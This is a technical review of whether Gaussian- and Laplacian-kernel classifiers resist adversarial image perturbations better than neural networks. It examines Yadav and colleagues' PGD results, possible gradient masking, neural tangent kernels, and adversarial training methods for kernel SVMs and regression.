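In 2015 Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard showed that a classifier's family can limit its margin. They proved upper limits on the average margin of linear and quadratic classifiers that hold however they are trained. Suppose a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally frequent classes. Its average $L_2$ margin is the average of $y(\langle w,x\rangle+b)/\|w\|_2$. The $b$ terms cancel between the classes, leaving half the difference between the class means, projected onto the direction of $w$. So the average margin is at most half the distance between the class means. For quadratic classifiers the limit involves second moments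 instead, and it can be larger when two classes have similar means. Nobody has a comparable limit that separates Gaussian-kernel machines from deep networks, so the comparison rests on experiments.

### Models, tuning and attacks

Yadav and colleagues ran their main experiments on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST (an extended reconstruction of MNIST). Each dataset has ten classes of 28×28-pixel images. The kernel machines use the Gaussian or Laplacian kernel with ridge regression, logistic regression or an SVM. The networks are a fully connected network, LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network from 1998) and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. The comparison also includes adversarially trained versions of the fully connected network, LeNet-5 and logistic regression with the Gaussian kernel.

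Each model used the settings that gave the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images. The search covered eight length scales from 0.05 to 6 and five penalties for ridge regression, and four length scales from 0.5 to 4 and five learning rates for logistic regression. Choosing by ordinary accuracy is a sound precaution, because choosing by accuracy under attack would favour settings that weaken the attack without making the model more robust.

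The attacks are PGD and APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the lower of the two robust accuracies is kept. SPSA is used as a check. The $L_\infty$ budgets go up to 55/255, far above the usual 8/255.

### The ranking depends on the budget

The PGD results without adversarial training, in per cent, are:

| | FashionMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
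| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

On FashionMNIST the kernel machines are well ahead of the networks. On KMNIST both networks are ahead of all four kernel machines at 8/255, and the WideResNet is still slightly ahead of Laplacian ridge regression at 12/255 (84.2 against 82.5 per cent). At 20/255 the Laplacian machines lead, but the Gaussian SVM still trails LeNet. The pattern on QMNIST is similar. At 8/255 the WideResNet scores 98.3 per cent, Laplacian ridge regression 96.5 and LeNet 96.4, but at 20/255 ridge regression leads by about ten points.

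Yadav and colleagues say that the accuracy of kernel machines "degrades more gracefully", and the tables support that. On two of the three data sets, the broader claim that kernel machines are more robust holds only for perturbation budgets well above 8/255.

The average margin is the area under the robust-accuracy curve. Joining the tabulated PGD results with straight lines and taking the area underneath therefore gives an average attack distance for each model, with misclassified images counted as zero. On FashionMNIST this distance is about 6/255 for LeNet, 10/255 for the Gaussian SVM and 16/255 for the Laplacian SVM, which is nearly three times LeNet's. On KMNIST the models are much closer, at about 22/255, 20/255 and 23/255 in the same order.

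Because LeNet is a small, dated network, Yadav and colleagues also trained the WideResNet, and found that it loses accuracy faster than LeNet as the budget grows. On FashionMNIST the WideResNet drops to 13.5 per cent at 4/255, so a larger network does not help there. On the other two sets it beats LeNet at every budget up to 12/255, which narrows or reverses the kernel machines' lead at ordinary budgets.

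They also split each data set into its 45 pairs of classes and trained two-class models. As the budget grows, the kernel machines beat the networks on most pairs. The largest gap they quote is for T-shirts against bags, where Gaussian logistic regression is 70.3 points ahead of the fully connected network at a budget of 20/255. Under $L_2$ attacks on all ten classes, Laplacian ridge regression does about as well as networks adversarially trained with an $L_2$ budget of 1.

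### The 73 per cent on KMNIST

The most striking result is for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST. At a budget of 40/255, Yadav and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

| Model | Robust accuracy at 40/255 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 16.2% |
| Gaussian ridge regression | 12.5% |

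If correct, a convex training problem that takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor outperforms adversarial training that takes 12 to 15 minutes.

Gaussian logistic regression gives up some accuracy on unaltered images. On FashionMNIST it classifies 87.0 per cent of them correctly, against 90.5 for LeNet and 93.6 for the WideResNet, and only its adversarially trained version does worse. On QMNIST the gap to LeNet is smaller, 97.5 against 98.9 per cent.

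The table puts the networks at a disadvantage. On KMNIST, they were adversarially trained with a budget of 16/255 but are compared at 40/255. Networks can be trained for larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, about 76/255, and it kept 89 per cent accuracy under PGD at that budget. KMNIST is a harder data set, but adversarial training could surely achieve more than 28 per cent accuracy there at 40/255.

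The SVM's entry of 16.2 per cent also conflicts with the tables that compare SPSA with PGD, where the Gaussian SVM keeps only 3.9 per cent accuracy at 40/255 on KMNIST. The entry is meant to be the lower of two attack results, so it cannot be 16.2 per cent if one of them is 3.9. Perhaps the two numbers come from SVMs with different settings. At 3.9 per cent, the SVM would drop below ridge regression to last place, and the top three places would stay the same. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

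#### Why logistic regression stands out

Logistic regression with the Gaussian kernel is 61 points ahead of both ridge regression with the same kernel and logistic regression with the Laplacian kernel, which keeps 12.5 per cent. A gap this large may be a real effect of combining this loss with this kernel, or the attack may fail on this model in particular.

There is a specific way in which it could fail. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss can also be written as

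$$\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_y(x),$$

with $p_j$ the softmax probability of class $j$. In multi-class kernel logistic regression, the ten scores at any input add up to zero, provided that training starts from zero weights or includes a ridge penalty. This is because the weights of each training point are proportional to sums of terms of the form "label minus probability", which cancel over the classes. Now suppose the scores are small, so that every $p_j$ is close to 1/10. The sum in the formula is then about a tenth of the gradient of the total score, which is zero. Only $-\nabla f_y(x)$ remains.

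PGD would then lower the correct class's score without taking the runner-up's score into account. Han and Rubinstein's plain descent used the same objective and failed on most digits for a narrow Gaussian kernel. No published result shows that the scores of Yadav and colleagues' model are that small. An easy test would be to multiply all the scores by a constant, which changes no decisions, or to repeat the attack with the margin loss.

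Yadav and colleagues ran only the cross-entropy attack from the AutoAttack ensemble. The full ensemble would have included such a test, because it also uses the scale-free DLR loss.

On FashionMNIST, the accuracy of Laplacian logistic regression under attack falls from 33.8 per cent at 32/255 to 26.0 per cent at 55/255, while that of the Laplacian SVM falls from 12.7 to 0.3 per cent. The small drop for logistic regression may be another sign of masked gradients, since Athalye and colleagues list an attack success rate that hardly rises with the budget among the symptoms. The drop would also be small if a few classes, perhaps trousers and bags, really do lie far from the rest.

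#### How much the black-box check can detect

Yadav and colleagues respond to the concern about masking by pointing out that SPSA was weaker than PGD on the exact kernel machines. But SPSA is very weak in their set-up because it averages only 16 random directions per step, or 32 for logistic regression. In 784 dimensions, the resulting gradient estimates typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 and 0.2, respectively, with the true gradient. On KMNIST at 40/255, the Gaussian SVM retains 58.9 per cent accuracy under SPSA and 3.9 per cent under PGD. PGD could therefore miss many adversarial examples and still outperform SPSA.

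SPSA also maximises the same cross-entropy loss, so any fault in the loss would affect it too. The published SPSA comparison for Gaussian logistic regression covers FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the source of the 73.4 per cent figure.

PGD can fail even on a smooth score, so their other reply, that kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces, does not settle the matter. Until someone attacks this model with another loss, 73.4 per cent is an upper bound that may be very loose.

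### Attack distances image by image

Robust accuracy summarises a whole test set, so a high value could come from a few very robust classes. Yadav and colleagues therefore also compare models on single images. They took 388 FashionMNIST test images that every model classifies correctly. For each image and model, they estimated the attack distance, the size of the smallest successful $L_\infty$ perturbation, by running APGD and bisecting on the perturbation budget. They then divided the attack distance for logistic regression by the attack distance for another model on the same image.

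The median attack distance ratio is above 1 even against the adversarially trained fully connected network and LeNet, which were trained with a budget of 8/255. The median ratio against these two networks is nearly 2 on 423 KMNIST images and above 1 on 479 QMNIST images. Adversarially trained logistic regression has the largest attack distances of all.

Using only images that all models classify correctly removes the effect of ordinary accuracy, which is sensible for comparing distances but hides the main weakness of logistic regression. A bigger problem is that the ratio of two attack distances does not determine the ratio of the true margins, because each distance is only an upper bound on the margin. If the attack overshoots by a factor of 2 on the kernel machine and is nearly exact on the network, the measured ratio will be about 2 when the true ratio is 1.

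A certificate would repair this, and only the kernel machine needs one. If the kernel machine's certified radius at an image exceeds the network's attack distance, its true margin there is larger, because

$$\frac{\text{true margin of the kernel machine}}{\text{true margin of the network}}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{certified radius of the kernel machine}}{\text{attack distance of the network}} .$$

Yadav and colleagues computed no certificates. They say that certification is known to be hard for networks and that the non-convex boundary makes it challenging for kernel machines too. It may still be feasible for the Gaussian SVM on FashionMNIST. On that dataset, PGD makes LeNet misclassify more than half of the images it had classified correctly, at a budget of 6/255, about 0.024. The verifier SAVer certified 99 per cent of MNIST digits for a Gaussian SVM at 0.03. FashionMNIST is harder, and SAVer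 does not cover the Laplacian kernel, but certifying even a third of the images would prove part of a comparison that is now only measured.

### Colour photographs and tabular data

The evidence for kernel machines is weaker on CIFAR10. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes against frogs and dogs against ships. On four of the five, kernel machines beat the fully connected network, by up to 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under $L_2$ attacks and better under $L_\infty$ attacks. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR10, which does not fit the LeNet results.

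Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only simpler data sets on which kernel machines are competitive, and they regard harder ones as outside the scope of their paper. This is a fair limit on the claim, but it means the comparison does not cover the kind of images for which people normally use large networks.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Laplacian ridge regression and the fully connected network are about equally robust.

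For tabular data, they used an attack that changes customer or website records only in ways that keep them valid. The results on three data sets at a budget of 0.03, after the attack has corrected invalid records, are mixed:

| Robust accuracy | Fully connected network | Ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (websites) | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank Marketing (customers) | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
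| Adult (incomes) | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

The recursive feature machine is a kernel machine that adapts its kernel to the data. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on Phishing and Bank Marketing but less robust on Adult, a result they plan to investigate. At this budget, though, the kernel machine that wins on Phishing loses on Bank Marketing, and vice versa. The percentages cover only records that satisfy the validity constraints, and these records differ between stages. On Bank Marketing at a budget of 0.075, ridge regression has 89.7 per cent accuracy before the attack and 91.9 per cent after its first stage. An attack cannot improve accuracy on a fixed set of records, so small differences in this table mean little.

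### Length scale, smoothness and penalty

If kernel machines differ this much from one another, a model's settings matter as much as whether it is a kernel machine. Yadav and colleagues varied the settings of ridge regression one at a time and attacked each version with PGD.

With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally raised robust accuracy under strong attacks but often lowered ordinary accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the data set. Failed attacks may account for some of the gain in robust accuracy.

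The experiments compared Matérn kernels with smoothness $\nu=1/2$ (the Laplacian kernel), $3/2$, $5/2$ and infinity (the Gaussian), using the same length scale $\sigma$ and penalty. Robust accuracy fell as $\nu$ rose on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. On FashionMNIST the curves stayed close together without a clear order. At a fixed length scale, $\nu$ changes both how rough the score is and how far a training point's influence reaches, so these results don't show whether roughness itself makes a score harder to attack. Five length scales away, the similarity is 0.0067 for the Laplacian kernel and 0.0000037 for the Gaussian, a factor of about 1,800. Distant training points therefore still affect the Laplacian score where the Gaussian score is close to zero. Rescaling $\sigma$ for each $\nu$ to give the kernels a similar reach could separate the two effects.

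The ridge penalty $\lambda$ made little difference until it became large. Large values improved robust accuracy under strong attacks on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy, and they brought no consistent benefit on SVHN. The weights $c$ solve $(K+\lambda I)c=y$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of $K$, the solution is close to $c=y/\lambda$, so all training points of a class get nearly the same weight. The classifier then compares an input's total similarity to each class. Its boundary can no longer bend around single training points, which explains the lost accuracy and, plausibly, the gained robustness.

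The same reasoning may apply to logistic regression. A single gradient step from zero weights also gives all points of a class the same weight, and training that stops early stays close to that solution. This would fit logistic regression's low ordinary accuracy and its slow decline under attack. But it would also fit the small scores that could make a cross-entropy attack less effective, so we cannot use it to choose between the two explanations of the 73.4 per cent.

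### Learning the kernel

An ordinary kernel treats all directions in the input space alike. A recursive feature machine replaces $k(x,z)$ with $k(\sqrt M x,\sqrt M z)$, where the matrix $M$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Training alternates between fitting ridge regression with the current $M$ and setting $M$ to the average of $\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top$ over the training points. This update stretches directions in which the score $f$ changes a lot.

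Yadav and colleagues found that this often raises ordinary accuracy and that further rounds lower robust accuracy, at least with the Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST and QMNIST, plain ridge regression was more robust at all budgets. On FashionMNIST, the two methods were about equally robust.

SVHN shows the exchange most clearly. With the Gaussian kernel and a length scale of 0.05, their results in per cent were:

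| $L_\infty$ budget | Fixed kernel | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 40/255 | 15.8 | 2.3 |

Learning the kernel raises ordinary accuracy by 20 points but lowers accuracy at 8/255 by 13 points. Yadav and colleagues call the Gaussian feature machine the most robust model on SVHN, but the fixed kernel it started from is more accurate at every budget from 4/255 up. (The Gaussian ridge regression in their main SVHN comparison uses different settings.) The fixed kernel's slow decline also calls for caution, because a length scale of 0.05 is extremely narrow unless the images were rescaled first. Two images at a distance of 1 would have a similarity of $e^{-200}$, and the gradients of such a kernel are of little use to an attacker.

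Robustness falls because a perturbation $\delta$ of the input moves the kernel's argument by $\sqrt M\delta$, which can be as long as $\sqrt{\mu_{\max}}\,\|\delta\|_2$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. The simple certified radius for the Gaussian kernel therefore changes from $\sigma m$ to $\sigma m/\sqrt{\mu_{\max}}$. Since $M$ comes from the gradients, it stretches the directions an attacker would choose anyway. A larger feature-space margin $m$ can compensate, but in these experiments it evidently did not.

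### More random features

Random feature classifiers let us vary the number of parameters without changing the kernel. Yadav and colleagues trained ten-class versions with 10,000 to 60,000 features, repeating the training with several random draws. For the Gaussian kernel, both ordinary and robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features, under both PGD and SPSA and with either the cross-entropy or the square loss. With enough features, these classifiers were often more robust than the networks. For the Laplacian kernel with the cross-entropy loss, robustness also rose under both attacks, although PGD greatly overestimates it. With the square loss, robustness varied erratically as features were added.

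This appears to contradict a theorem. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyse random features regression in the limit where the input dimension, the number of features and the number of training examples grow in proportion. Yadav and colleagues summarise the result as showing that having too many parameters hurts robust generalisation. They say their own experiments cast doubt on whether it holds in practice, and they suspect that its assumption of isotropic features makes it too pessimistic.

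The experiments do not test the theorem very directly, because it concerns adversarially trained regression and these classifiers had ordinary training. The ten-class models also have 10,000 to 60,000 features, and each of the three data sets has 60,000 training images, so the sweep stops about where overparametrisation would begin. The two-class experiments include an overparametrised model, with 20,000 features for about 12,000 training images. With the Gaussian kernel, the larger model was again more robust than the smaller one, which had 5,000 features.

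The approximation itself would also lead us to expect a steady rise. With few features, the score equals the kernel machine's score plus random ripples, which an attacker can exploit. As the number of features grows, the ripples shrink and the classifier approaches the exact kernel machine and its level of robustness, whether high or low. Adversarially training random feature classifiers with, say, 10,000 images and up to 100,000 features would properly test the theorem.

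### Kernels that behave like networks

The neural tangent kernel is derived from a neural network, unlike the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights at those inputs. In the limit of infinite width, training the network is equivalent to kernel regression with this fixed kernel. If kernel machines were inherently robust, one using this kernel should be more robust than the corresponding neural networks.

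Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks with small learning rates on MNIST and on distinguishing cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR10. Throughout training, the input gradients of the network and the kernel machine pointed in nearly the same direction. Perturbations computed from the kernel alone lowered the network's accuracy about as much as a white-box attack on the network, and by the end of training both attacks reduced accuracy to zero. The kernel attack required the architecture and training data, but not the network's weights or any queries to it. This supports Wang's observation that the two kinds of model fail in similar ways, at least for networks wide enough to behave like their kernel.

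The kernel also helps to locate the weakness. Let the Gram matrix $K$ have eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\mu_i$, and let $k_x$ be the list of similarities between $x$ and the training points. Kernel regression without a penalty then splits into a sum of features,

$$f(x)=\sum_i \frac{v_i^\top y}{\mu_i}\,k_x^\top v_i .$$

Tsilivis and Kempe tested each term as a separate classifier. Terms with large eigenvalues tended to stay accurate under a one-step attack, while many of the others predicted the class well on clean images but failed under attack. The RKHS norm may explain the difference. The squared norm of the $i$th term is $(v_i^\top y)^2/\mu_i$, so a term with a small eigenvalue needs a large norm to fit a given part of the labels, and a large norm permits steep slopes.

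They tried to fix this by keeping only the robust terms, but could not get useful accuracy without giving up robustness. A ridge penalty is a milder version of the same fix, since it multiplies the $i$th term by $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$. Its modest effect in Yadav and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this failure.

Changing the kernel works better than trimming it. In networks of ordinary width, the tangent kernel changes during training, and adversarial training changes it differently from ordinary training. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tested whether the robustness comes from the changed kernel. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, adversarially on CIFAR10, froze its tangent kernel and subtracted the network's own output, so that only the kernel carried over. Then they trained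 a new classifier on the frozen kernel using only unaltered images.

Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the new classifier kept 55.5 per cent accuracy, against 51.8 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on unperturbed inputs was somewhat lower than the network's. Using the kernel from about the tenth epoch raised robust accuracy to 62.1 per cent. On CIFAR100, the frozen kernel gave 27.4 per cent and the network 24.4 per cent.

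Even with the kernel of an ordinarily trained network, robust accuracy was 41.4 per cent, with a spread of almost 10 points between runs, although the network itself had practically none. Loo and colleagues' explanation is that the kernel becomes robust only late in training, when the network has already fitted the data with earlier, fragile versions of it. These results come from PGD attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the 41.4 per cent in particular is worth checking with a second attack that uses a different loss.

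Both sets of experiments use kernel machines, which are all linear in a fixed feature space. One classifier is as fragile as the network it imitates, and the other is slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network it came from. The difference in robustness comes from the kernel. Yadav and colleagues' results also vary most with the kernel, from 73.4 per cent for one to 12.5 per cent for another under the same loss, budget and data.

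## Training kernel classifiers for larger true margins

Ordinary training uses the score only at the training inputs, so changing the kernel, length scale or penalty affects the true margins only as a side effect. Adversarial training changes the objective to penalize the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each training input.

### The min-max problem

For a kernel classifier and a budget $\varepsilon$, adversarial training means solving

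$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)+\lambda\|f\|^2$$

over the whole RKHS. With the perturbations fixed, the objective is convex in $f$, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the outer problem stays convex. The hard part is the inner maximum, the attacker's search, because the loss is not concave in $\delta_i$.

The training loop of Mądry and colleagues, which runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights, would also run on a kernel machine. But if PGD misses the worst perturbation, the training loss underestimates the worst-case loss, and the weight updates can lower it further by making PGD less effective instead of moving the decision boundary.

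The ordinary representer theorem also does not apply, because it requires the losses to depend on $f$ only through its values at the training inputs. Here the losses depend on the values of $f$ throughout a ball around each input, so a component of $f$ orthogonal to every $k(\cdot,x_i)$ can affect them.

For a continuous kernel, the optimality condition of this convex problem implies that the minimiser is a weighted combination of functions $k(\cdot,x_i+\delta)$, where $\delta$ runs over the worst perturbations of $x_i$. The kernel sum is therefore centred on the attacked inputs instead of the training inputs. However, the worst perturbations depend on $f$, and one input may have several. Yadav and colleagues name a representer theorem for exact robust training as a particularly important open problem.

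Practical methods replace the inner maximum with something easier to compute. One group lets the attacker move the image $\Phi(x_i)$ freely in feature space, where the score is linear. The other uses the gradient of the score at $x_i$.

### The adversary inside an ordinary SVM

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the usual norm penalty already amounts to training against an adversary. Suppose the adversary may shift each training image $\Phi(x_i)$ by a vector $d_i$, and the lengths of all the shifts may add up to at most $c$. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, then

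$$\max_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-y_i(\langle f,\Phi(x_i)+d_i\rangle+b)\big]_+=\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-y_i(f(x_i)+b)\big]_+ + c\,\|f\|,$$

where $[u]_+$ means the larger of $u$ and zero.

A shift of length $s$ raises a hinge loss by at most $s\|f\|$, so all the shifts together add at most $c\|f\|$. The adversary can reach this bound by choosing a point that lies on the hyperplane or on the wrong side of it. Such a point exists because the classes are not separable. Its hinge loss is at least 1, so using the whole budget on it adds exactly $c\|f\|$.

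SVMs usually penalise $\lambda\|f\|^2$ instead of $c\|f\|$, but a non-zero solution of one problem also solves the other when $c=2\lambda\|f\|$. For example, if an SVM with $\lambda=1$ ends training with a norm of 50, training has implicitly guarded against a total shift of 100, an average of 0.01 per point for 10,000 training points.

This adversary has one budget shared across all the training points, whereas a test-time attacker has a separate budget for each input. The condition on separability matters for Gaussian kernels, which map distinct inputs to linearly independent images and can therefore separate any labelling of them. For such a kernel, the right-hand side is still an upper bound on the worst loss, but the equality can fail.

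### A feature-space budget for every point

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, give each training point its own budget. Their method, adv-SVM, starts from another theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. If a kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs and decreases with it, a change of length at most $\varepsilon$ in the input moves its image by at most a fixed distance $\rho$. For the Gaussian kernel,

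$$\rho=\sqrt{2-2\exp(-\gamma\varepsilon^2)} .$$

The images of the allowed inputs lie inside a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\Phi(x_i)$. Letting the attacker use the whole ball can only make the attack stronger, and it makes the inner maximum trivial. The worst shift has length $\rho$ and points straight at the hyperplane, which lowers the score margin by $\rho\|f\|$. The training problem becomes

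$$\min_{f,b}\ \frac12\|f\|^2+\frac Cn\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-y_i(f(x_i)+b)+\rho\|f\|\big]_+ ,$$

with $C>0$ setting the weight of the losses. This problem is convex and contains no inner search.

Wu and colleagues describe training with the new loss as equivalent to adversarial training. This holds for an attacker who perturbs the data in feature space, but the new loss is only an upper bound on the adversarial loss when the attacker edits the input.

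If a training point's loss is below 1, its score margin exceeds $\rho\|f\|$, so its feature-space margin exceeds $\rho$, and the RKHS-norm certificate gives it a certified $L_2$ radius of more than $\varepsilon$. One can therefore count the certified training points from their losses alone.

#### When the budget is too large

Because every active loss now charges for the norm, a large enough budget makes $f=0$ the best solution. The threshold has a simple form. Take two classes of equal size. Near $f=0$ every hinge term is positive, so the average loss is

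$$1-\Big\langle f,\ \frac1n\sum_i y_i\Phi(x_i)\Big\rangle+\rho\|f\| .$$

No $f$ can bring this below 1 if $\rho$ is at least the length of the averaged vector, which is half the distance between the two class means in feature space. The problem is convex, so $f=0$ is then the global minimum for any $C$.

In the two-centre example, with the centres $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ as the training points, the vertical axis separates the points with a true margin of 1. But training returns the zero function even for smaller $\varepsilon$, starting at 0.93 for $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.53 for $\gamma=1$. With $n$ training points and a kernel so narrow that their images in feature space are nearly orthogonal, the largest usable $\rho$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for 10,000 points.

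#### Doubly stochastic gradients

An exact solver needs the kernel values between all pairs of training points. Wu and colleagues avoid computing them by approximating the functional gradient with two random draws per step, one of training points and one of random features for the Gaussian kernel. Each step adds a new term to $f$ and multiplies all earlier coefficients by

$$1-\eta_t\Big(1+\frac{\rho C}{\|f\|}\Big),$$

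with $\eta_t$ the step size. Ordinary training has the same update without the fraction, so the defence amounts to some extra shrinking and costs almost no time. The program does not even store the random features, because it can regenerate each one from its seed.

The expected squared error of the score falls like $1/t$ after $t$ steps with shrinking step sizes, and nearly as fast with a constant step size. The proof assumes that $\|f\|$ stays above $\rho C$, although the algorithm starts from $f=0$.

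The experiments cover pairs of classes, such as cars against trucks in CIFAR10 and zeros against fours in MNIST8m, an enlarged version of MNIST. All the Gaussian-kernel models use 1,024 random features. FGSM is a single gradient step of full size, and ZOO is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. The accuracies, in per cent, for ordinary training and adv-SVM with a constant step size are:

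| Attack | Cars and trucks, ordinary | adv-SVM | Zeros and fours, ordinary | adv-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.65 | 75.22 | 99.48 | 99.46 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 65.10 | 74.65 | 98.82 | 99.45 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 63.32 | 66.37 | 97.82 | 99.20 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.30 | 51.76 | 89.42 | 95.46 |
| ZOO | 52.76 | 54.90 | 91.90 | 95.32 |

Training took 18.7 minutes on the cars and trucks, compared with 18.0 minutes for the ordinary model and about 11 hours for an earlier adversarial method for linear SVMs.

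The defence barely reduces ordinary accuracy, but on photographs it helps little against the stronger attacks. It raises accuracy by nearly ten points against FGSM but by only three against PGD with ten steps. The Carlini–Wagner figures are hard to interpret because that attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the set-up states no limit on its size. If there was no limit, an accuracy of 95 per cent mostly reflects how often the search failed. The theorem covers Euclidean budgets, whereas a budget of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD normally refers to $L_\infty$, which allows a much larger Euclidean change.

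### The same idea with a squared loss

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, study the feature-space attacker for regression, where the target $y$ is a number. They too can solve the inner problem exactly:

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\rho}\big(y-\langle f,\Phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\rho\|f\|\big)^2 .$$

A feature-space shift of norm at most $\rho$ changes the prediction by at most $\rho\|f\|$, and the worst shift changes it by exactly this amount in the direction that increases the error. The squared error under the worst shift is therefore an upper bound on the squared error under any input change that moves the image by at most $\rho$, since every such change produces one of these shifts.

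Ribeiro and colleagues also list the input radii that a given $\rho$ covers for common kernels. For kernels that depend on distance, they use the squared feature-space distance in place of the distance, so their radii are too large whenever $\rho<1$. With a Gaussian kernel and $\rho=0.01$, the guarantee covers input changes of up to 0.01 length scales, not 0.1.

#### Solving it by repeated ridge regression

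The norm sits inside the square, so the problem is not ordinary ridge regression, but a known identity reduces it to a series of them. For positive $a$ and $b$,

$$(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\ \frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta},$$

with the minimum at $\eta=a/(a+b)$. The algorithm applies this to each training point. It fits a weighted kernel ridge regression, computes a new $\eta$ for each point, and repeats. Usually a few rounds are enough, each with the $O(n^3)$ cost of solving a full kernel system.

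If we write the errors as $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$, the ridge penalty in each round is

$$\lambda=\rho^2+\rho\,\frac{\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|}{\|f\|} .$$

The penalty rises when the data are noisy and falls when the function needs a large norm. In Ribeiro and colleagues' bounds, the best penalty for ordinary ridge regression depends on this ratio of noise to norm, which the user has to know or estimate by cross-validation. Their method gets comparable error rates with $\rho$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, without requiring knowledge of the noise. That default suits clean data, but they suggest keeping $\rho$ fixed against an attacker whose budget does not shrink as the data set grows.

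#### Results under attack

One of their benchmarks, Abalone, asks for the age of a shellfish from its physical measurements. The scores are $R^2$ on test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative value is worse than always predicting the mean:

| Training method | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.1 | $L_\infty$ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
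| Feature space, default $\rho$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature space, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature space, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input space, $L_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input space, $L_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default setting improves robustness without lowering the score on clean data. A larger $\rho$ protects against the strongest attack but lowers that score by a third.

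Training against input perturbations, the original min-max problem, did hardly better than ridge regression, even though an exact solution would have the lowest possible training loss under its own attack, apart from the effect of any penalty. Its $R^2$ was 0.41 lower than that of a method that optimises only an upper bound, which suggests that 300 passes of a gradient method did not come close to solving the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The comparison supports their method as a practical choice but does not show that feature-space perturbations are the better target.

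They leave classification to future work. But the squared loss works with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and both the threshold at which training returns zero and the certificate carry over. If $|y-f(x)|+\rho\|f\|$ is below 1, then $yf(x)$ exceeds $\rho\|f\|$, just as for adv-SVM.

### Penalising the gradients

A feature-space method limits the slope of the score everywhere, through the norm. A gradient penalty limits it only at the training inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko derived theirs from their certificate, the ratio of a score difference to a gradient difference. The cross-entropy loss already enlarges the score differences, so they added a penalty on the gradient differences, called Cross-Lipschitz regularisation. It averages

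$$\|\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_m(x_i)\|_2^2$$

over all training inputs $x_i$ and all pairs of classes $l$ and $m$. For a kernel machine, each gradient is linear in the weights, so the penalty is a convex quadratic function of them and training stays convex.

Of Hein and Andriushchenko's three Gaussian-kernel classifiers for MNIST, the one trained with this penalty had the largest average attack distance and the lowest test error. They report that the changes needed to flip its decision were so large that the altered images really did show another class.

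Compared with no penalty, the gradient penalty increases both the certified radii and the attack distances, but the RKHS-norm penalty gave a larger average certified radius. This makes the attack distances harder to trust, because the attack linearises the scores and the gradient penalty flattens them. A classifier can satisfy the penalty by having small gradients at the training inputs and steep slopes a short distance away, which would increase the measured attack distances without enlarging the true margin. We cannot tell from the published averages how much of the gain in attack distance came about this way.

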